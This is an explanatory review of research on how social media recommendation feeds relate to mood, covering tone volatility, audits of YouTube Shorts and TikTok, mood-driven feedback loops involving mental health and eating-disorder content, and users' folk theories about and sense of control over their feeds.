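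The teenagers were this calm partly because they managed their feeds. They followed accounts that made them feel good, hid or blocked others, and withheld likes from anything they didn't want to see more of. One girl did this so thoroughly that Instagram kept showing her animals and inspirational posts when she wanted funny memes. When a sad or hostile video appeared, they flicked past it within moments, a habit the researchers call backpedaling. Some also hid the number of likes on posts to avoid comparing themselves with others.

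People can't always skip a post in time. One boy remembered a video that started out fine and ended by making fun of disabled people. Because the tone changed within a single post, reordering the feed could not have prevented it. Notifications, which come from outside the feed, also caused ups and downs. A 17-year-old girl said they sometimes made her anxious and sometimes excited, depending on whether she expected bad or good news. Several participants had turned off some or all notifications to escape what Landesman and colleagues call "notification whiplash".

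The two studies may disagree because they involved different people. The teenagers did not need to have a mental illness to take part, and many of the adults in Milton's workshops watched TikTok or YouTube as well as Instagram. The adults also recalled notable episodes, and people tend to remember intense feelings better than dull ones, while the teenagers mostly described what was happening as they scrolled. However, Landesman and colleagues did not measure how the teenagers felt before opening the app, and the emotional training and frequent surveys may have steadied their moods. Their finding of "little fluctuation" also comes from interpreting the interviews rather than from calculations using the survey answers.

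### Measuring volatility

To find out whether a feed is volatile, researchers need to know the tone of each post and the order they appeared in. Suppose someone rates six posts from −2 (very sad) to +2 (very cheerful). The table shows two possible orders for these posts.

| Order of posts | Average | SD | Squared changes between neighbours | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, −2, −2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 16, 0, 0 | 3.2 |
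| +2, −2, +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16 |

The average and the standard deviation are identical, because neither takes order into account. The last column does. It takes the difference between each post and the one before it, squares it so that rises and falls both count as positive, and averages the results:

mean squared change = [(x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)² + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)²] ÷ (n − 1)

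Here x₁ is the tone of the first post, x₂ the tone of the second, and n the number of posts. The first feed changes tone once, by 4 points, so its score is 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2. The second changes by 4 points every time and scores 16. A viewer of the first feed has a cheerful spell followed by a gloomy one, while a viewer of the second has the repeated changes in tone that people in the workshops complained about. A study that compared only averages would find no difference between the two feeds.

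If the six posts were in random order, the score would average 9.6. Comparing a real feed with a shuffled copy of itself would test the workshop participants' theory. If the software takes no account of tone, directly or indirectly, the two should have about the same score. A much lower score for the real feed would mean that posts of similar tone cluster together, perhaps because they share a topic, while a much higher one would mean that the feed alternates between tones more than it would by chance.

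The measure also has limits. Because it squares each change, one drop of 4 points counts as much as four separate changes of 2. A welcome rise adds as much to the score as an unwelcome fall of the same size. The measure describes the posts, not people's moods, so a researcher studying mood swings in the second sense has to ask people how they feel after each post and apply the formula to their answers.

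The largest study of emotional variation on people's phones, *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026), measured that variation with the standard deviation. It collected 111 million screenshots from 145 adults over a year, one every five seconds while the phone was in use. An image-recognition model rated each screenshot from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). Participants also completed questionnaires on depression and anxiety every two weeks.

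How much the tone varied within a day did not predict depression or anxiety. The estimated effect on depression was −0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 60, effectively zero. But people tended to report more symptoms of depression at the next questionnaire when the average tone of the content on their screens was more negative than usual for them. This link was strongest when the content was also low in intensity, more gloomy than shocking, and such content went with higher anxiety too. The study was observational, so low mood may have led people to gloomier content.

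This is only weak evidence against the idea that swings in tone do harm. A cheerful morning followed by a grim evening would have the same standard deviation as a day that alternated between cheerful and grim every few seconds. The screenshots also included messages, maps and email, not just feeds. The model's ratings of how positive a screenshot was agreed only moderately with people's ratings (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the model may miss the emotional meaning of text, so it could rate a death announcement in plain type as neutral.

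Kelly and colleagues also found large differences between people. They estimated how each person's depression score changed with the variability of their screen content, and the estimates had a spread of 1.63 points around an average close to zero. More variable days may therefore go with worse symptoms in some people and better symptoms in others. Because the screenshots are in time order, researchers could calculate the mean squared change from the same data.

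### What audits show about tone from post to post

Two audits of YouTube Shorts tracked the tone of successive recommendations. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) used a program to open videos in a browser with no account or viewing history, then scroll through the next 50 recommendations. The three sets of starting videos covered the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, Taiwan's 2024 election, and everyday subjects such as pets, music and sport. The program watched each video for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to 60 seconds. A language model then labelled each of the 685,842 videos collected as joyful, sad, angry, fearful or neutral, based on its title and transcript.

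The starting videos about the South China Sea were mostly neutral or angry. Joy was much more common and anger less common in the first recommendations, and this trend continued further down the feed. The starting videos about Taiwan were mostly neutral and also gave way to more joyful ones. Feeds that started from everyday subjects were already joyful or neutral and hardly changed. So the abrupt change happened when the feed moved away from a serious subject that the researchers had chosen. It went from heavier to lighter videos, the opposite of the unwelcome abrupt change that workshop participants described.

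*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared Shorts with YouTube's longer videos, again starting from the South China Sea dispute. Recommendations became more joyful and less angry in both formats. In Shorts, the change came suddenly, from the first recommendation, and the rise in joy was almost five times as large. The average anger score in Shorts fell from about 0.3 to just under 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

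When the program watched every Short for 60 seconds, the tone also began to jump at regular intervals. Dagtas and colleagues traced this to advertisements, which typically appeared as every fifth video. Anger dropped and neutral tone spiked each time. Cakmak and colleagues saw a similar oscillation in the 60-second feeds that started from the South China Sea, and suspected that sponsored videos caused it. This is the clearest repeated change of tone in either audit. Someone who watches a run of upsetting videos to the end could see a cheerful advert in the middle.

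Both audits average the tone at each position across many feeds, so neither reports volatility as the workshop participants experienced it. If half the feeds went from a happy video to a sad one and the other half went from sad to happy, every viewer would experience a sudden change in tone, but the average would be the same at both positions. To measure these changes, the researchers would have to calculate the size of the change within each feed before averaging across feeds.

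They would also need more reliable labels. The language model that Cakmak and colleagues used was right about 67% of the time on test sets of Reddit comments and written dialogues. If every video in a feed were joyful and the model mislabelled a third of them at random, about 44% of neighbouring pairs would have one correct label and one wrong one, and a perfectly steady feed would look choppy. Text may also be a poor guide to Shorts. Dagtas and colleagues looked for transcripts and found that most of the videos had music and no speech.

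Programs also don't scroll the way people do. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes such bots' behaviour as often artificial and warns that audit findings can be hard to reproduce and can quickly go out of date. Someone with a long viewing history, who lingers on some videos and flicks past others, could be shown a very different sequence of videos than a browser with no history.

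Viewing histories offer a rough check on people's estimates of how negative their feeds are. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) used software to judge the tone of videos in TikTok users' histories from the videos' descriptions. The software agreed with human readers on 73% of a test sample. Depending on the user, it rated 8% to 30% of videos as negative and 20% to 49% as positive. The negative shares are well below the 41% implied by Verasight respondents' estimates of how much of their social media was negative or distressing, though a video's description may be milder than the video.

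The TikTok shares can be used to estimate how often the tone would flip by chance, though they don't include the order of the videos. If 20% of someone's videos are negative, 35% are positive, and the order is random, about 14% of moves to the next video would go directly from positive to negative or back (2 × 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.14), or about 14 flips in an evening of 100 videos. Abrupt changes could therefore be common in a mostly pleasant feed, even if the software isn't designed to produce them.

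### Experiments on switching

No published experiment appears to have tested the complaint directly by showing people the same emotional posts in a smooth or a choppy order and comparing their moods. Several have tested parts of it.

Some of the low feeling that people blame on the mixture of posts may come from constant switching. Katy Tam, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, found that people expected to be less bored if they could skip between videos but became more bored when they did (Medical Xpress, 2024). *Swiping more, thinking less* separated the act of swiping through short videos from their content. Swiping made people less inclined to think analytically, and a drop in positive mood helped to account for the effect. Neither result depends on emotional contrast between the videos. An effect of switching would also fit the boredom of the teenagers on Instagram. A fair test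 of volatility would have to keep the number of swipes the same in both groups.

An experiment on studying comes closer to showing a sudden mood change. In *Laugh before You Study*, students watched either funny videos or blocks of colour before a learning video. The funny videos put students in a better mood, but their emotions became significantly more negative after the learning video. The other group's emotions improved slightly, though not significantly. The researchers suggested a comparison effect, in which a lesson seems duller after comedy and livelier after blocks of colour. The same thing might happen when a sad post follows a joke, but a dull lesson isn't distressing. The students who had watched comedy also started the lesson in a better mood, so their mood had more room to drop.

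Audiences can also like changes of tone. Ghasemi, Astvansh and Sepehri (2026) analysed 33,598 podcast episodes on YouTube and 3,381 TED Talks, and found that those whose emotional tone flipped more often between positive and negative drew more engagement. Two laboratory experiments supported a causal link. They also note that, as in the example of six posts, emotional sentences cancel out when researchers average a whole talk. But a speaker arranges the highs and lows of a talk to make sense together, while a feed puts one stranger's grief next to another's prank. Engagement also doesn't show whether the audience felt better or worse.

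An experiment registered as *Emotions and Social Media Content* could come closer to an answer. It shows participants a feed of short videos in random order and asks them to report their emotions. A third of the videos are political, a third are likely to make viewers envious, and a third cover other subjects. The main outcomes concern how positive or negative people feel about different kinds of video, but the random order could also let researchers compare reactions to the same kind of video after a pleasant one and after an unpleasant one. Data collection runs until 31 December 2026.

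## Why do people say a feed follows or deepens their mood?

Some people complain that their feed gets stuck on one theme, which is the opposite of the complaint about mood swings. When they feel low, the feed fills with videos about feeling low, and they feel worse. Such a feed could have a mean squared change close to zero, so it would count as steady in a study of volatility. People often describe this as a feedback loop, in which their mood affects which videos they linger on, and that affects what the software shows them next.

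### The loop, step by step

Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of this loop in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*. Between March and September 2025 they interviewed 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19, 19 of them female, recruited through schools, youth organisations and the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity. Before the interview, each participant sent in 2 to 10 screenshots of typical or personally meaningful posts from their TikTok For You page or Instagram Explore page, so the hour-long conversations could start from real posts.

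The loop begins when someone in a low mood pauses briefly on a post. A 19-year-old woman gave the example of someone who isn't feeling great, opens Instagram for a break and pauses on a couple of videos that match how they feel, "and then it just spirals". People may pause on a post without wanting more like it. Participants said they had also engaged with posts out of curiosity or concern, or to disagree or offer support, and still saw similar ones afterward.

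The feed then shows more videos on the theme. Participants said these could deepen a low mood or prompt them to compare themselves with others. Some loops were pleasant, with comforting videos strengthening a sense of belonging.

A feed can also keep showing a theme after the mood has passed. Videos linked to a difficult period often came back after the person's life had moved on, and participants described feeling "stuck". Many found that steering the feed elsewhere was slow and unreliable.

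A small hesitation could grow in this way even under a simple rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each topic's share of tomorrow's feed equals its share of today's watch time. Sad videos make up 10 of the 100 videos in today's feed. A viewer in a low mood watches each of them for 20 seconds and every other video for 10, so sad videos take up 200 of 1,100 seconds, or 18%, and get that share of the next day's feed. If the viewer keeps watching sad videos for twice as long as the others, their share rises to 31%, 47% and then 64% over the following three days. If the viewer's mood then lifts and they watch every video for 10 seconds, the share stays at 64%. It falls only if they spend less time on each sad video than on the others.

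Winstone and colleagues built their theory from what participants told them. They used the screenshots only to prompt conversation, and they did not measure mood or the mix of videos in anyone's feed. The participants were volunteers, some from mental health networks, and the researchers did not record who had a history of mental illness. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how young people understand the loop, but much weaker evidence that feeds changed after a bad day.

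### Comfort and harm from the same material

Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) used the same 27 interviews in a companion paper, *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, to study how different kinds of post affected people. They sorted the posts into seven kinds: entertainment, shopping, identity, mental health, news and activism, body image, and AI-generated content. Participants described benefits and risks in all seven.

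Mental health posts helped when people felt alone. An 18-year-old woman said that someone stuck in their room could still see on their phone that others were going through the same thing. But a 17-year-old participant said that the sadder she was, the more she interacted with videos about self-harm or eating disorders, because they felt relatable. She said she might have scrolled past them in a happier mood.

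Sometimes a viewer's reaction to the same kind of post changed over time. One participant found self-harm posts validating at 13, later came to see them as harmful, and was distressed when they kept appearing years afterwards. In another case, the posts themselves changed. An 18-year-old woman liked a trend in which people showed tattoos covering their old self-harm scars, and she kept interacting with it. She stopped watching when people began posting recent injuries as part of the trend.

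The number of distressing posts matters too. A 17-year-old who wanted to stay informed about conflicts said that one distressing news video would not overwhelm her, but that a lot of them sometimes did. Checking posts one at a time would miss this. The University of Bristol policy briefing *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* therefore calls on the UK government and Ofcom to make platforms assess the cumulative effect of recommendations on children as well as individual posts.

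Adults tell similar stories about break-ups. In *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken*, the journalist Jonathan Wolfe describes Jasmine Barnett, a 27-year-old accountant. Days after she ended a relationship, break-up videos replaced the comedy sketches and fitness clips in her TikTok feed. She welcomed them at first, especially the ones analysing why relationships fail. After several weeks she wanted to move on, but by then her feed was full of weeping women and tarot readers, and the videos returned when she tried to block them. She said they kept her in a "depressive state".

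Ana Ruiz, 35, said that break-up posts on Instagram helped her understand what had been wrong with her relationship and that she "felt seen". Jason Salem, in his late twenties, spent hours a day watching videos that discussed attachment theory or promised to fix his relationship, and he believes they prolonged his grief. Michael Rich, who founded the Digital Wellness Lab, compared the effect to ripping off a scab again and again. Neither Ruiz nor Salem can know how quickly they would have recovered without this content, and a reporter writing about break-up feeds will naturally hear from people with strong views of them. TikTok has acknowledged that a break-up video can "inadvertently reinforce a negative personal experience" for someone who has just separated, and in 2021 it said it was testing ways to avoid showing such videos in clusters.

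A feed that stays on one theme can also be what someone wants. In *‘For the First Time, I Felt Seen’*, Dawson, Street and Flower (2026) analysed written answers from 47 autistic adults aged 18 to 29, 44 of them in the UK, about what helped them feel safe and included on social media. Many were happy "just observing" other autistic people, without posting or commenting. One said seeing autistic creators post about stimming (repetitive movements or sounds that many autistic people find calming) made their own autism feel "less shameful". Several had deliberately trained their feeds to show hobbies and people who made them feel good.

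Dawson and colleagues asked mainly about what helped, and they recruited people who already used social media, so they probably heard less from those who had given up on it. Still, their respondents and the teenagers who felt stuck both describe a feed that kept returning to something personal. The autistic adults had mostly chosen the theme, and it was part of their identity, while the teenagers' themes came from a bad period they hoped to leave behind.

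Posts about recovering from an eating disorder are a difficult case because people seek them out to get better. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 people in the UK aged 18 to 25 who had experienced disordered eating. According to Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, participants described watching a single recovery video and then getting a run of harmful ones. Griffiths and colleagues then measured how closely the two kinds of video are associated.

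Researchers examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained material that could encourage an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons. They then obtained a month of viewing data from 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders. People who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The rank correlation was 0.91, and 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for how much TikTok each person watched. They found no clear relationship between the amount of recovery content and the severity of symptoms, but 42 people are too few to detect a small or moderate one.

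Griffiths and colleagues think the software links the two kinds of video because both hold the same people's attention, but their data can't rule out that people with eating disorders look for both. They also classified videos by hashtag, and people who promote eating disorders sometimes use recovery hashtags.

### The feed as a mirror

A feed has to match a person closely to validate them, and that closeness can be disturbing. Some teenagers in the first paper by Winstone and colleagues found it intrusive or "creepy" that platforms seemed to infer their interests or emotional states so accurately. *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds*, an article in The Conversation, reports that other teenagers think it is fair to give up personal data in return for an "algorithmic mirror". They also say they can easily ignore recommendations that contradict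 their view of themselves, although the article questions this.

A feed reflects what held someone's attention, which can differ from what they believe or enjoy. An 18-year-old who had been the only trans pupil in a school of a thousand told Winstone and colleagues that he found reassurance in LGBT videos on TikTok. People who made homophobic videos used the same hashtags, so their videos reached him too. When he commented to object, he got more of them, so his feed matched the subject he cared about but not his views on it.

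Some people also worry that others will see their mood reflected in their feed. Several adults in design workshops run by Milton and colleagues held a folk theory that the researchers call "algorithmic leakage". One participant reasoned that because everyone knows recommendations follow viewing history, anyone who glances at the screen can infer what its owner has watched. Another expected to be "judged for having mental health content on my feed". Because of the stigma around mental illness, participants felt they had to be constantly on guard about what they watched, which itself made them anxious. Someone could therefore find videos about depression helpful and still dread one appearing on their screen in public.

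They also suspected that data from other services reached their feed. One participant thought that searching for symptoms elsewhere had affected their feed, and another blamed cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. A student interviewed by Türkkan and Yücel (2026), in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, believed that his feed drew on what he had said and heard that day, which made it feel like a replay. Neither group of researchers tested these beliefs about how data moves between services.

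Someone who infers an illness from another person's feed could easily be wrong, since people also linger on videos about an illness out of curiosity or worry about a friend. That may not reassure the phone's owner, who still has to deal with what others assume. Fear of these assumptions could also affect research. Participants in the interviews by Winstone and colleagues chose which screenshots to send, and some may have left out the most revealing posts.

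### Do vulnerable people get different feeds?

Audits with test accounts don't depend on users' impressions. *#BigTech @Minors* (Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues, 2025) audited YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Accounts that behaved like struggling adolescents received over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than accounts that behaved like their peers. Recommendations also adjusted to a child's apparent age after a single session. The percentages are relative, so an increase from 10 to 17 distressing videos per thousand would count as 70%.

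Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested one part of the loop more closely, whether lingering on mental health videos brings more of them. They created 30 new TikTok accounts and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help, with phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day while a language model judged whether each video was about mental health.

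The accounts differed in how long they watched. All of them watched each video for about 7 seconds, roughly the time a person might need to decide whether to keep watching. "Engaged" accounts then watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest. "Avoidant" accounts did the reverse, and "passive" accounts watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds. No account liked anything or followed anyone, so only searches and watch time could shape the recommendations.

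| Behaviour after the search | Share of feed about mental health | Videos out of 40 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | about 45% | 18 |
| Passive | about 16–20% | 6–8 |
| Avoidant | about 11–13% | 4–5 |

Watch time alone therefore made a large difference. The wording of the search hardly affected how many mental health videos appeared, but it did affect their tone. Among engaged accounts, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. Potentially harmful videos appeared in every group. A smaller number were about suicide or self-harm, and the largest categories were milder, such as videos that encourage people to diagnose themselves.

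These results support only part of the invented example with sad videos. Lingering on mental health videos did raise their share of the feed, but the share levelled off after several days. Under the example's rule, they would have filled almost the whole feed by then. For the passive accounts, which treated every video alike, the share dropped sharply on the second day instead of staying the same, as it would have in the example. TikTok's software seems to limit how far one topic can spread and to let it fade unless the viewer keeps lingering.

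The share of mental health videos did not fall to zero. Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, which would fit the teenagers' reports of old themes returning. But all 30 accounts had searched, so there was no comparison group to show how many mental health videos new users get without searching. Some of the 11% to 20% may be what TikTok shows everybody. Either way, a passer-by could see such a video on the phone of someone trying to avoid those videos.

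The audit has other limits. Its engaged accounts spent an extra 25 seconds on every relevant video, a much stronger signal than hesitating "a couple of times". The language model's labels were also unreliable. In a check of 100 videos against a human reader, it scored 77 out of 100 at spotting mental health videos but only about 64 at recognising the supportive or potentially harmful ones. Programs have no moods, so researchers can only assume that a sad person would behave like an engaged account.

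Real users' viewing records fill part of that gap. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without. Those with eating disorders received disproportionately more videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and more that promoted eating disorders, according to a later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026). The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so heavier use doesn't account for the difference.

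People with eating disorders were much more likely to receive dieting videos but only slightly more likely to "like" them. The reviewers take this as a sign that the software responds to passive signals such as watch time. The audit by Jamie and colleagues shows that watch time alone can produce such an effect. Searching for diet videos or following diet accounts could also lead people to receive more of these videos without liking any.

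Meta has found a similar pattern among teenagers on Instagram. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story based on an internal document, the company surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year and then sampled what they saw over three months. In the survey, 223 teenagers said they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Posts that displayed or judged bodies, or related to disordered eating, made up 10.5% of what this group saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. A broader set of posts, which also included risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what this group saw, compared with 13.6% for the others.

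Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers sought out the posts. The survey question makes this harder to determine because it asked how teenagers felt after using Instagram, and seeing more of these posts may have made them more likely to end up in the unhappy group.

Other studies have tested whether the posts make people feel worse, which is the last step in the loop. Griffiths and colleagues summarise experiments in which young women who watched videos about dieting or appearance, or videos promoting anorexia, reported lower body satisfaction and self-esteem in the short term. There is little evidence over longer periods. A nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive diet videos, and that both increased over time. The analysis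 did not separate changes within each person from differences between people. Another study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no significant effect between TikTok use and body image, but it was too small to detect a modest one.

### Does the feed change, or what people notice?

A person in a low mood may notice and remember more of the sad videos in a feed that hasn't changed. Suppose a viewer sees 100 videos every day, and 10 of them are sad. The viewer might remember 2 of the sad ones on an ordinary evening and 6 after a bad day, so the feed would seem three times as sad.

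Much of the testimony could be read this way. Türkkan and Yücel interviewed 28 students at a Turkish university who used their phones for at least four hours a day. One of them, a 23-year-old woman, said she mostly saw depressing posts at night and funny ones by day, and that her feed also seemed to change with her mood. Her viewing habits at night may have changed the ranking, or she may have been more receptive to sad posts when she was tired and alone. Barnett was recalling a break-up from two years earlier.

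People may also look for posts that match their mood. Jeff Guenther, a therapist who makes TikTok videos about relationships, told Wolfe that grieving people seek out videos that keep the feeling going, partly because it helps them feel connected to their former partner. In that case the feed is showing them what they looked for, even if they later regret looking.

Selective memory can't explain the audit results, because test accounts have no memories. It also can't explain the differences between the viewing records of people with and without eating disorders. But those studies compare different accounts or groups, while the teenagers and the student in Turkey were comparing the same person's good and bad days. Neither kind of study recorded how a user's mood changed from day to day.

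Both explanations can be true. If a low mood makes someone notice a sad video, they will probably stay on it a little longer, and the software would then respond to that signal by changing the feed. To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers would have to track people's moods through experience sampling and record every video they see. They could then check whether the share of sad videos rises in the hours after a low mood, and compare that share with what people remember. Kelly and colleagues collected screenshots that record what people saw, but their fortnightly questionnaires are too infrequent to follow a loop that users say can take hold within days.

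## Why do people feel they cannot control what a feed shows them?

To stop a feed from showing heavy videos or an old theme, a person has to act on the feed and then watch for a change. Many users say they can't find the right action, or that they take it and can't tell what it did. They lack a sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their results. Milton and colleagues use a model by the design researcher Don Norman to explain how people lose it.

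### Acting on a feed and reading its response

Norman's action cycle, which he popularised in *The Design of Everyday Things*, describes how people use almost any object. Someone with a goal acts on the object, looks at what happened and decides whether they have reached it. If they haven't, they try again. Norman calls the gap between what a person wants to do and what the object lets them do the gulf of execution. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling, from the state of the object, whether the action worked.

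Don Norman's example of bad design is a door with no sign of whether to push or pull. People often choose wrongly, but they notice at once that the door hasn't moved and try the other way. With a feed, people can't tell so quickly whether a control has worked. Someone presses "not interested" and the next video is about something else, but it might have been anyway, and a video like the one they rejected appears three days later.

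Milton and colleagues argue that Norman's model leaves out emotion. A confusing door delays a person for a few seconds, but one workshop participant couldn't get rid of posts that trivialised or glamorised inpatient psychiatric treatment, and others said such content could make them relive distressing experiences. The researchers therefore describe entanglement as six breakdowns in the cycle, three on the acting side and three on the reading side, along with the feelings that go with each.

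| Breakdown | Side | What goes wrong | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Acting | The person can find no feature that does what they want | A feed drifted from science and gardening to anti-vaccine videos, and its owner found no way to reset it |
| Guessing | Acting | Several features might work, and nothing shows which one will | People who wanted to avoid a topic had to choose between "not interested" and "do not recommend", and some tried blocking |
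| Flattening | Acting | People use one feature for different purposes, and the software treats them all alike | A comment that corrects a stigmatising post counts as interest in it |
| Dangling | Reading | The person acts and sees no change | One participant blocked a source "like seven times" and still saw its content |
| Overloading | Reading | One action brings several changes, some of them unwanted | Liking one psychology quote filled a timeline with inspirational quotes |
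| Disempowering | Reading | The feed changes, and the person has no feature to start or stop the change | A feed that someone had spent time shaping went back to generic videos |

Flattening and overloading are easy to confuse because a single button can cause both. In flattening, the software receives the same signal whether a person comments in support or in anger. In overloading, one press has several results. For example, participants believed that sending a video to a friend also changed the friend's recommendations. One wanted to share posts without passing on "other personal metadata", because friends seemed to get suggestions related to what the participant watched. That side effect is worrying for someone who watches videos about their own illness.

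Guessing often led people to use the wrong tool. One creator's videos ranged from ghost stories to horror, and a participant wanted to see only the ones they liked. Blocking would have removed all of the creator's videos, because it applied to the creator rather than to a type of content.

Dangling is harder to interpret, because a person can see no change even when the software has responded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone watches 100 videos a day, that 10% of them are about dieting, and that pressing "not interested" cuts the share to 7%. The daily count also varies by chance, typically by about 3 videos either way, which is as large as the cut. About one time in four, this person would count at least as many dieting videos the day after pressing the button as the day before, and might reasonably conclude that it does nothing. Milton and colleagues' definition includes both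 this case and a button that really has no effect, and the frustration is the same in both.

### Social buttons that now train the ranking

Milton and colleagues suggest that all six breakdowns arise because platforms combined two systems that used to be separate, the social network and the recommender system. In a social network, people like a post to encourage a friend, comment to talk and share to pass something on. A recommender system needs evidence about what each person wants to see. When platforms added recommendations, they kept the social buttons almost unchanged and began using likes, comments and shares as that evidence. They added only a few controls meant for the recommender, such as "not interested".

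A user who likes a friend's post sends a message to the friend and a signal to the ranking software, and can't send one without the other. The researchers contrast this with adding a search box to an email program. The search box is visibly separate, so a user who gets bad results knows which part failed.

Following someone has changed in the same way. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 users of Chinese apps such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (a photo and video app also known as RedNote). One of them followed 6,000 accounts, which she compared to seeds. She followed people so that the feed would show her more posts like theirs, and had no interest in "remembering their names".

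In *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) asked 24 users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter to think aloud as they judged posts in their feeds. Many wanted a feed built around people they cared about. Participants also judged posts in more detail than they could express through a like or a few seconds of viewing.

The combination of two systems explains the trouble with likes, comments, shares and follows fairly well. It explains less about watch time, which isn't a social gesture, or the lack of a reset, which would annoy users even on a recommender with no social features. Milton and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they haven't compared people's sense of control on platforms that keep the two systems apart. They also don't think a separate button for every purpose would solve the problem, because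 such a crowded interface would also be stressful.

### How users' theories of the feed have changed

Because people can't see how a feed ranks posts, they build folk theories about how it works. In the mid-2010s, many Facebook users had no such theory because they didn't know that Facebook filtered their feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and income. They asked participants whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) believed that every post from their friends appeared there.

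Many of those users blamed themselves for the posts they missed, thinking they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Others thought that friends had left them out. The feed's ranking had affected how some people understood their friendships, as in the paper's title, *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*.

Eslami and colleagues then built an application that showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with only the posts Facebook had shown them. People who hadn't known that Facebook filtered their feeds were surprised and angry, and participants were most upset about missing posts from close friends and family. By the end of the session, most were content with their feeds. When the researchers emailed them two to six months later, satisfaction had mostly stayed the same, but people said they used Facebook more actively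 and felt more in control of it. The study had no comparison group, so some of that change may have come from spending up to three hours discussing Facebook with a researcher.

Awareness doesn't seem to have the same effect now. The British teenagers whom Winstone and colleagues interviewed in 2025 mostly knew that their behaviour shaped their feeds. Some had learned this at school, from relatives who understood technology, or by making videos themselves. They still felt they had little control. A 17-year-old said the software also recorded her "involuntary actions", so she didn't "really get a choice in the matter". Learning that a filter exists may help a person who was blaming their friends, but it helps much less if the person already knows about the filter and can't predict how it will respond. The teenagers were also discussing feeds of strangers' posts, whereas Facebook users in 2015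 could visit a friend's page to find what they had missed.

A later study, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, collected ten folk theories, some of them unexpected, from 40 Facebook users and found that people made plans based on them. In earlier research that Feng and colleagues describe, Facebook users believed they would see more from friends who resembled them. Some visited friends' profiles or tagged them in posts so those friends would appear more often.

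People can keep following plans like these even if the theory behind them is wrong. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* compares these theories with beliefs about heating studied in 1986. Some people correctly saw a thermostat as a switch that goes on and off to hold a temperature. Others thought it worked like a valve, so that turning it up further would heat the house faster. When they turn the dial to maximum, the house gets warm, and nothing shows them their mistake. Similarly, a Facebook user who tags a friend and then sees more of that friend may think the tag worked, when the friend may simply have posted more that week.

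More recent folk theories cover companies' motives as well as how feeds work. Participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops believed that companies design feeds to be addictive because attention earns them money, and that the software uses every interaction for that purpose at the expense of well-being. Many of the teenagers in Winstone and colleagues' study also called the platforms exploitative and said that they profit from people's emotions and reactions. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought that feeds promote provocative posts, even ones users don't want, because controversy draws engagement and engagement brings revenue. They also thought that very active users have too much influence over what everyone sees.

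Such beliefs affect how people react to help. When platforms showed them messages to stop scrolling or take a break, workshop participants often felt angry instead of reflecting on their habits. One found such a message "very patronizing because it was from the platform". Another found similar reminders useful when they came from creators.

### Which beliefs fit what is known about ranking

Several folk theories are broadly correct. Platforms do predict and reward engagement, and watch time counts. A participant who said that platforms make no distinction between clicking on something "because you like it or hate it" was right about the basic formula. Jamie and colleagues' week-long audit of TikTok only partly supports the belief that one search can change a feed for weeks.

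Users are only partly right that "any engagement is positive" to a feed. Instagram's Explore formula, for example, lowers a post's score when the user is predicted to ask to see less like it, but users can't tell how much weight that prediction carries.

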